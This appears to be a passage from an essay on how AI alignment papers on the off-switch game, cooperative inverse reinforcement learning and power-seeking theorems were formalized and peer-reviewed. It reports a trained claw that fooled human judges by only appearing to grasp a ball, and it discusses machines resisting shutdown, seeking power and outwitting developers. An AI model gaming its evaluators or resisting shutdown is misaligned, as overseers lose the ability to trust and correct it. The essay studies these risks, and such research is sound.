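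Instead of proofs, they offered reviewers a concrete way of building the system and experimental evidence, both missing from Omohundro's talk. Developers pretrain a large network on data and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each step of the argument refers to this process, and they cite experiments that illustrate the steps on a small scale. In one, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. In another, an agent learned to collect keys for opening boxes during training, when keys were scarce. When keys later outnumbered boxes, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

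Ngo and colleagues add a little evidence of their own, using questions from an earlier study. That study had tested whether language models could answer questions about their own design and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo and colleagues put the questions to a version of GPT-4, which answered 85% correctly. This is evidence that the model had information about itself, but not that it would use the information to deceive anyone.

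They also define their most disputed term. On their definition, a network plans towards internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It represents predictions about which actions would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses these representations to choose actions that it predicts will lead to a favoured set of outcomes.

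Nobody could prove a theorem from this definition as it stands, because "consistently" and "represents" have no exact meaning. But it gives researchers something to look for inside a trained network. Ngo and colleagues cite a study in which an agent trained to play Capture the Flag had particular neurons that became active when its flag was taken. The power-seeking theorems don't deal with what happens inside a trained network.

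A reviewer can check whether the claw experiment happened as described and whether it shows the problem it is meant to illustrate. The step from a simulated claw to a system that could outwit its developers is still a bridging claim, but it starts from small experiments instead of a mathematical model. An experiment on a trained network at least involves a learned policy.

### Separate tracks for position papers

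Ngo and colleagues submitted their paper before the main machine learning conferences had separate tracks for position papers. ICML announced the first in December 2023. Under the *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023), reviewers would judge submissions mainly on whether they presented a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure. NeurIPS followed in 2025. Its first call listed seven criteria, including clear reasoning, the importance of the topic, and a fair account of opposing views. NeurIPS told reviewers that they need not agree with the position, and it exempted authors from the checklist, which asks about theorems and experiments.

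Bostrom's essay would still struggle to meet the latest calls for position papers. Both conferences define a position as a view about what should be *done*, and ICML's reviewers look for a call to action, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis predicts how agents would behave. ICML also requires positions to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", a standard that Bostrom's unquantified "many" and "likely" make difficult to meet. Bostrom could solve the first problem by using the thesis to support a recommendation, such as that laboratories should test whether their models resist shutdown. For 2026, NeurIPS adds that the urgency of a position doesn't excuse weak arguments for it, a warning that seems especially relevant to papers about catastrophe.

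The tracks have accepted few papers so far. The figures below come from ICML's fact sheets (2024, 2025) and two NeurIPS reports on its 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Conference | Position papers accepted | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 75 | 27.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 73 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 40 | 24.5% |

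The 40 NeurIPS papers came from 496 that remained after withdrawals and initial screening, an acceptance rate of about 8%. At the main track's rate, about 122 would have got in. The organizers deliberately kept the number small to give each paper more attention, and turned down some with high scores, so the low rate isn't a measure of quality. They also left out some technically strong papers that they thought needed too much specialized knowledge for a broad discussion.

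That last policy could have hurt papers that use mathematics to argue about AI risk. In a post about the track's second year, NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics. The organizers promised to recruit reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks, make acceptance rates more consistent across tracks, and give more weight to how well authors argue.

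Submissions rose to 969 in 2026, but NeurIPS rejected 178 without review for breaking its rule against AI-written papers and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied. The organizers complained that AI-generated text makes reviewers do checking that authors should have done. A well-written essay, like a correct proof, is now weaker evidence that someone has thought hard about the subject.

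Authors can still use mathematics in a position paper. In one of ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially and prove a result about their own model of progress. Another, by Jha, Švarc and Bagiński, is purely conceptual. They distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment" and argue that work that helps with one can be counterproductive for another. In 2016, no track at these conferences would have been an obvious place for their paper.

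### Other explanations for acceptance

Reputation could have helped the CIRL paper, whose authors included Russell, the textbook author, and Pieter Abbeel, a leading robotics researcher. Reviewers at these conferences aren't supposed to know who wrote a submission, although they can sometimes guess. But the project that ICML rejected in 2018 came from the same research centre and was Hadfield-Menell's idea, so reputation wasn't enough to get it accepted.

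A familiar framework probably matters more. CIRL, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the power-seeking theorems all use reinforcement learning, which many reviewers already understood and considered useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares invented their own model, a universe of regions. Most of the safety papers Krakovna highlighted at NIPS 2016 were about inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety the next year. There are exceptions, though. The paper that ICML rejected also used reinforcement learning, while UAI accepted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a much more abstract paper about agents that learn to predict one another in arbitrary computable games.

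Experiments alone don't explain the pattern either. The CIRL paper had one experiment, and a reviewer wanted another with real data. Turner and colleagues got a paper into NeurIPS in 2021 with worked examples but no experiments. Chan's ICML submission had experiments and wasn't accepted.

Timing is the hardest explanation to separate from the form of the papers. According to Chan, researchers working on CIRL wrote about a "robot" partly because some academics in the mid-2010s were still "pretty allergic to the term 'AI'". This fits Hadfield-Menell's remark that the motivation for CIRL couldn't have got through peer review in 2015. By 2024, Ngo and colleagues could write about artificial general intelligence in the first sentences of an ICLR abstract. They had posted their first version in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and by the time they submitted to ICLR, reviewers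 had seen how quickly language models were improving. The same paper might have been rejected in 2016, with or without theorems.

Most of these cases make sense if reviewers wanted authors to show what a new framework was good for. The theorems in the CIRL paper did this even though reviewers found them straightforward or doubted the proofs. New experiments and analyses helped *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and a user study helped *AvE*. Ngo and colleagues may have done the same by connecting old arguments to published experiments. If so, a theorem is one of several ways to satisfy a reviewer, and it is especially useful when the machines in question don't exist and so can't be experimented on.

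A handful of cases can't show why any of these papers was accepted or rejected. The papers differ in too many ways, and they are not a random sample. Accepted papers are easier to find, and informal papers that researchers never submitted because they expected rejection have no reviews. Comparing every alignment paper submitted to ICLR, accepted or not, would be more informative. But even if formal papers had a higher acceptance rate, the theorems might not be the reason, because researchers who can prove theorems may also be better at choosing problems and writing papers.

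## How the need for a proof changed the arguments

The arguments presented at the conferences differed somewhat from those of Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom. To prove anything, researchers had to replace each loose idea with something they could calculate, and each replacement left something out. The table lists the main replacements. The power-seeking theorems take up two rows because they replace both the agent and the power it seeks.

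| Case | Informal premise | Formal stand-in | Why it made a proof possible | What dropped out | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | People misstate what they want | A human who knows $\theta$ exactly | $\theta$ is the only private information, so one coordinator can replace two players | People still finding out what they want; goals outside $\Theta$ | Chan and colleagues restored the first for bandit problems; the second remains open |
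| Off-switch game | People may have to stop a machine that has the wrong goal | A robot with accurate doubts and a human who can tell good plans from bad | A choice made with knowledge of $U$ is never worse on average than one made without it | Human error and ignorance; faulty robots; the source of the doubt | The same paper added error, Garber and colleagues added ignorance, and Carey studied faulty robots; the source of the doubt remains open |
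| Power-seeking: the agent | Very capable machines will pursue useful means | An optimal policy | Swapping two rewards swaps the best choice | Learned behaviour, and the goals that training produces | Partly restored by Turner and Tadepalli, and by Krakovna and Kramar |
| Power-seeking: the power | Machines will take resources that people need | Keeping options open | One agent's options are enough to calculate it | Resources and other agents | A conjecture, but no theorem |

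The CIRL paper opens with King Midas, who finds out what he wanted only after his wish comes true. In a CIRL game, he would know $\theta$ from the start, and his only difficulty would be communicating it to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economists' models of employers and employees, in which employees have desires of their own. In AI, they write, misalignment comes entirely from the difference between what the human knows and what the machine knows.

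Assuming that the human already knows $\theta$ greatly reduces the computation, because the imaginary coordinator only has to consider the possible values of $\theta$. If the human were still learning about $\theta$, the coordinator would have to allow for everything the human might have experienced. With one yes-or-no experience per step, there are $2^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps, or more than a million, and in the worst case the coordinator would have to tell them all apart.

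The human in the off-switch game can't write down her utility function, which is why the robot is uncertain, but if she is rational she can tell at once whether any plan is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a robot that knew her utility function might need an off switch, because she might know some crucial fact that it doesn't. Their theorems leave this case out. The paper also leaves several complications to future work, such as a second human or a penalty for disabling the switch.

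Turner and colleagues begin with an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People die in this story because the machine can use the matter they are made of, but the theorems include neither matter nor people. Philosophers have many accounts of power, and Turner and colleagues adopt one that applies even to a lone agent, so they could define power without modelling anyone else.

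Turner and colleagues knew of earlier research on games between an agent and a human, which used empowerment, the older measure of options. An agent that minimized the human's empowerment became hostile, and one that maximized it became helpful. But those agents were designed to affect the human's options, whereas Minsky's machine harms people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER has this side effect.

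They did begin to address learned behaviour, with a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has three outcomes that are easy to find and two that are nearly impossible to find. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is rewarded only for its final outcome, an agent that knows nothing has a power of 0.5. Its power rises to 0.75 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and to about 0.83 once it can reach all five. This is a sensible way to describe an agent gaining power by learning, but the main theorems don't use it.

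Most of what later researchers restored concerns people's mistakes, ignorance and uncertainty about their own tastes. None of the three cases has a satisfactory account of how training gives a machine its goals or its uncertainty. Krakovna and Kramar come closest, but they have to assume that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it. Human error is probably easier to model than the effects of training. A researcher can add human error as one more probability, but nobody has a mathematical description of what goals a large neural network will learn.

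### Reviewers, taste or simplification

There is limited evidence that reviewers' demands changed the arguments. If they did, drafts from before review should contain more of the original ideas than the published papers, and the reviews should ask for the cuts. The CIRL reviews suggest the opposite. One reviewer wanted real data, and another questioned the shared prior, which the published paper kept. The power-seeking paper was already about optimal agents in 2019, two years before NeurIPS accepted it. The best evidence that reviewers did change the arguments comes from only one paper, Chan's project on people who are still learning what they want, which shrank to the bandit problem after ICML's reviewers asked what theorems supported it.

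Authors can also adjust a paper to what they expect reviewers to want, and the reviews won't show it. Hadfield-Menell's comment that part of CIRL's motivation couldn't have got through peer review in 2015 suggests this happened with CIRL. But the comment is about how the paper presented its purpose, and doesn't explain why the human in the model knows $\theta$.

Another possibility is that researchers prefer elegant mathematics. The clearest sign would be an author who could prove two versions of a result and chose the more elegant one over the more accurate one. Shimi (2021), who trained in theoretical computer science, describes feeling this temptation in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* ("deconfusion" means turning a muddled concept into a clear one). To Shimi, mathematics looks more like real work than talking does. Shimi warns that researchers then judge a definition by mathematical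 standards such as elegance and generality, instead of by whether it fits the concept.

Shimi admits making a related mistake by rushing out a definition of goal-directedness in a forum post. No conference reviewer had asked for it, so researchers can drift towards convenient definitions without pressure from conferences.

The three cases show less sign of this. The off-switch proof takes a few lines, and the CIRL reviewers found the results straightforward, so neither paper looks like a search for beautiful mathematics. The power-seeking papers look more like one. Between 2019 and 2021, Turner and colleagues extended their theorems to far more distributions of reward functions, but still assumed a single, optimal agent. This generality also strengthened the argument, though, because a claim about "most goals" is weak if it depends on one particular way of choosing goals.

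The remaining explanation is that every model leaves things out. If that is all that happened, we would expect researchers to say that they started with the easiest version, and later work to fill the gaps as methods improve. Both are largely true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that they intended the off-switch model to be "as simple as possible". In the exchange about spherical cows, Turner told Ngo that formal theory about optimal behaviour is "strictly easier" than theory about nearly optimal behaviour, and that anyone who didn't understand the first had little hope of understanding the second. Ngo replied that theory about nearly optimal behaviour would be only very slightly more useful.

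Turner's remark is good evidence that ease mattered, but it doesn't explain why resources disappeared from the argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already proved a theorem about taking resources in 2016, using a model they built for the purpose. A general MDP has states and rewards but no built-in quantity of matter or energy, so a theorem about all MDPs of a certain shape doesn't cover resources unless someone adds them. Turner and colleagues chose MDPs because they wanted to study reinforcement learning agents. Both the reviewers and the researchers knew that framework well, so the causes are hard to separate.

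The best evidence of why these papers left things out would be dated drafts, with their reviews and the authors' notes on abandoned versions. The closest available evidence is the successive versions of the power-seeking paper. They mainly support the need to simplify as the explanation, since the researchers dropped restrictions when they found a way to prove more. Comparing formal papers written for conferences with ones written for no particular audience would also help. If both leave out the same things, reviewers probably aren't the cause. On the present evidence, the papers had to leave something out because they needed to simplify, and they left out resources and other people largely because they used a familiar framework.

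### The case against formalizing early

A simplification does little harm if researchers later address what they left out, but *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that they usually don't. It compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks much of this comes from selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and changes subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with one another in front of a judge. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Anyone can see that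 he has results, even though nobody can easily measure whether they make AI safer. Wentworth thinks that when this happens across a field, most people end up working on whatever is easy.

A third newcomer, Carol, gives up sooner. She wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to easier questions within seconds. Afterwards she might justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem easier and claiming that the problem would be impossible without that assumption, or by saying that her work is meant only for near-term systems.

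Wentworth says he won't argue that most of the field is like this, and he grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His explanation is also difficult to refute, because he expects people who avoid hard problems to always have some excuse. When a paper comes out, a sensible first step can look the same as an excuse. Readers can tell them apart later by whether anyone returns to the hard part.

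By that test, the record in the table is mixed. CIRL partly fits the pattern he describes. Malik and colleagues' fast algorithm works because the human already knows $\theta$. Anyone who drops that assumption to make the model more realistic also loses the algorithm, so success with the easy version made the hard version less attractive. But unlike Bob, Hadfield-Menell and Russell soon joined Milli in studying what happens when the robot's model of people is wrong, and Turner eventually decided that his theorems were practically irrelevant to alignment.

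Wentworth's complaint would apply equally to an experiment that someone ran because it was easy, so it is not an argument against mathematics. He thinks alignment needs more people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and he praises the researchers at a theory conference for making progress on the hard problems.

Shimi's worry, which is more specific to formal work, is that once a rushed definition is in print, researchers can study its properties indefinitely and forget to check whether it fits the idea they started with. In a comment on Shimi's post, Wentworth recommends working out definitions for at least three uses, one at a time, with the uses as different as possible, and only then trying to unify the definitions. He compares this to fixing a point on a map by taking bearings from several places.

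POWER would have benefited from this treatment. Turner and colleagues did test their definition on several small environments, including some where empowerment gives strange answers, but all of these concerned what one agent can reach. A test case with a machine that diverts a town's electricity would have shown immediately that the definition leaves out the town. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli proved their main theorem without using POWER. It concerns which outcomes a decision-maker chooses, but it still contains no second agent.

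### The case for theorems

People who defend theorems often argue that an experiment on today's systems may not show how a much more capable one will behave, especially in situations unlike its training or after it has built a successor. A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, however capable the system is. Defenders accept that data will be more useful if developers can improve their systems gradually and recover from mistakes, but they think proofs matter most if there may be only one chance to get it right.

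None of the theorems in the table gives this kind of assurance, because nobody can show that a trained system meets the assumptions. The off-switch game even suggests that deference may weaken as machines improve. The surer a robot is of its plan, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate from its owner, and a more capable robot will often be surer. This problem is much easier to see in the algebra than in Turing's remark about turning off the power, so a formal model can be useful for showing where a hoped-for guarantee fails.

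Assumptions don't have to be exactly true to be useful. A proof that a machine was safe under Newton's laws might still be reassuring in our world, where those laws are only approximately right, because physicists know how large the error is in each situation. But nobody knows how far a trained network is from an optimal policy, and for the robot in the lobby, unreliable doors were enough to reverse the count for some rewards.

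Contributors to a forum discussion, *A Brief Case for Theorems*, disagree about how well proofs have worked elsewhere. One says they have largely failed in deep learning, where systems are too complex for useful proofs. Others reply that cryptography depends on proofs, and that people who prove software correct often cite planes and trains as successes. One contributor adds that deciding what to prove can be most of the work and takes human judgement and ordinary language. This describes the three cases well. The proof that an expert can be a poor teacher is one worked example about paperclips and staples, and the hard part was inventing a game in which the question made sense.

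A more practical defence is that mathematical work is cheap compared with training large models, and many of the people who are good at it would not be equally good at machine learning experiments. Early theory can also identify problems that experimenters take up years later. CIRL gives this some support, since AssistanceZero took up the idea of an assistance game nine years later, though not that of the human as a teacher. The low cost matters less if a poor definition takes up other researchers' time.

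A further defence is that alignment researchers can't rely on the usual method of science and engineering, testing the thing itself and fixing what goes wrong, because the most dangerous machines don't exist yet. They therefore need every other source of knowledge they can find. Theoretical computer science offers some, because its practitioners are used to learning from problems they can't solve directly. For example, the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling, is fast in practice although some inputs would make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that adding a little random noise to even the bad inputs makes the algorithm fast on average.

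Some supporters read the power-seeking theorems in the same way, though the theorems don't support this reading. These supporters compare goals that don't lead to power-seeking to the delicate inputs, and conclude that a designer who aims for one will probably miss. The comparison is useful for suggesting what to check. Suppose the robot in the lobby values being off at 4 and the three rooms at 3, 2 and 1. If each value is wrong by up to 0.4, being off is still worth at least 3.6 and the best room at most 3.4, so the robot still shuts down. The theorems count complete exchanges of rewards between states, which are much larger changes than these errors. They show that goals favouring shutdown are outnumbered, but not whether a small mistake would turn one into a goal that doesn't favour shutdown.

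### Ideas that economists couldn't model

Something similar happened in economics. Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes an idea, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, that a country can stay poor because modern factories need a large market, and the market stays small until modern factories pay people higher wages. The idea depends on economies of scale, which economists didn't yet know how to put into a model of a whole economy. As they came to insist on models, they began to see the idea as meaningless rather than wrong. Krugman compares this to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the Niger, but also men with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers demanded better evidence, so they drew the coast accurately and left the interior blank.

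In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny recovered the idea with a simple model. Suppose each industry has ten workers, who make one unit each by traditional methods, and every unit sells for 1. A modern factory needs three workers plus half a worker per unit, and must pay each worker 1.3. If only one industry modernizes, its factory can still sell only ten units, so it earns 10, pays its eight workers a total of 10.4, and loses money. If every industry modernizes together, each factory pays its ten workers a total of 13 and sells 14 units at a profit. At a wage of 1.2 a lone factory would also make a profit, and at 1.5 factories would lose money even if every industry modernized. A country can therefore get stuck but doesn't have to, whereas the verbal versions had made the trap sound inevitable. Krugman concludes that economists were right to insist on models, and that losing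 some knowledge for a while may be unavoidable.

The power-seeking theorems leave out resources and other people, much as formal economics left out the idea Krugman describes. But economists nearly lost that idea because journals would no longer publish it in words, whereas the prose arguments about AI stayed in circulation, and ICLR published a new one in 2024. Krugman also had hindsight. Poor countries had existed throughout, and by the time he wrote he could judge that the neglected idea was sensible. Nobody can yet say the same of everything the alignment theorems leave out, some of which may turn out to be real and some imaginary.
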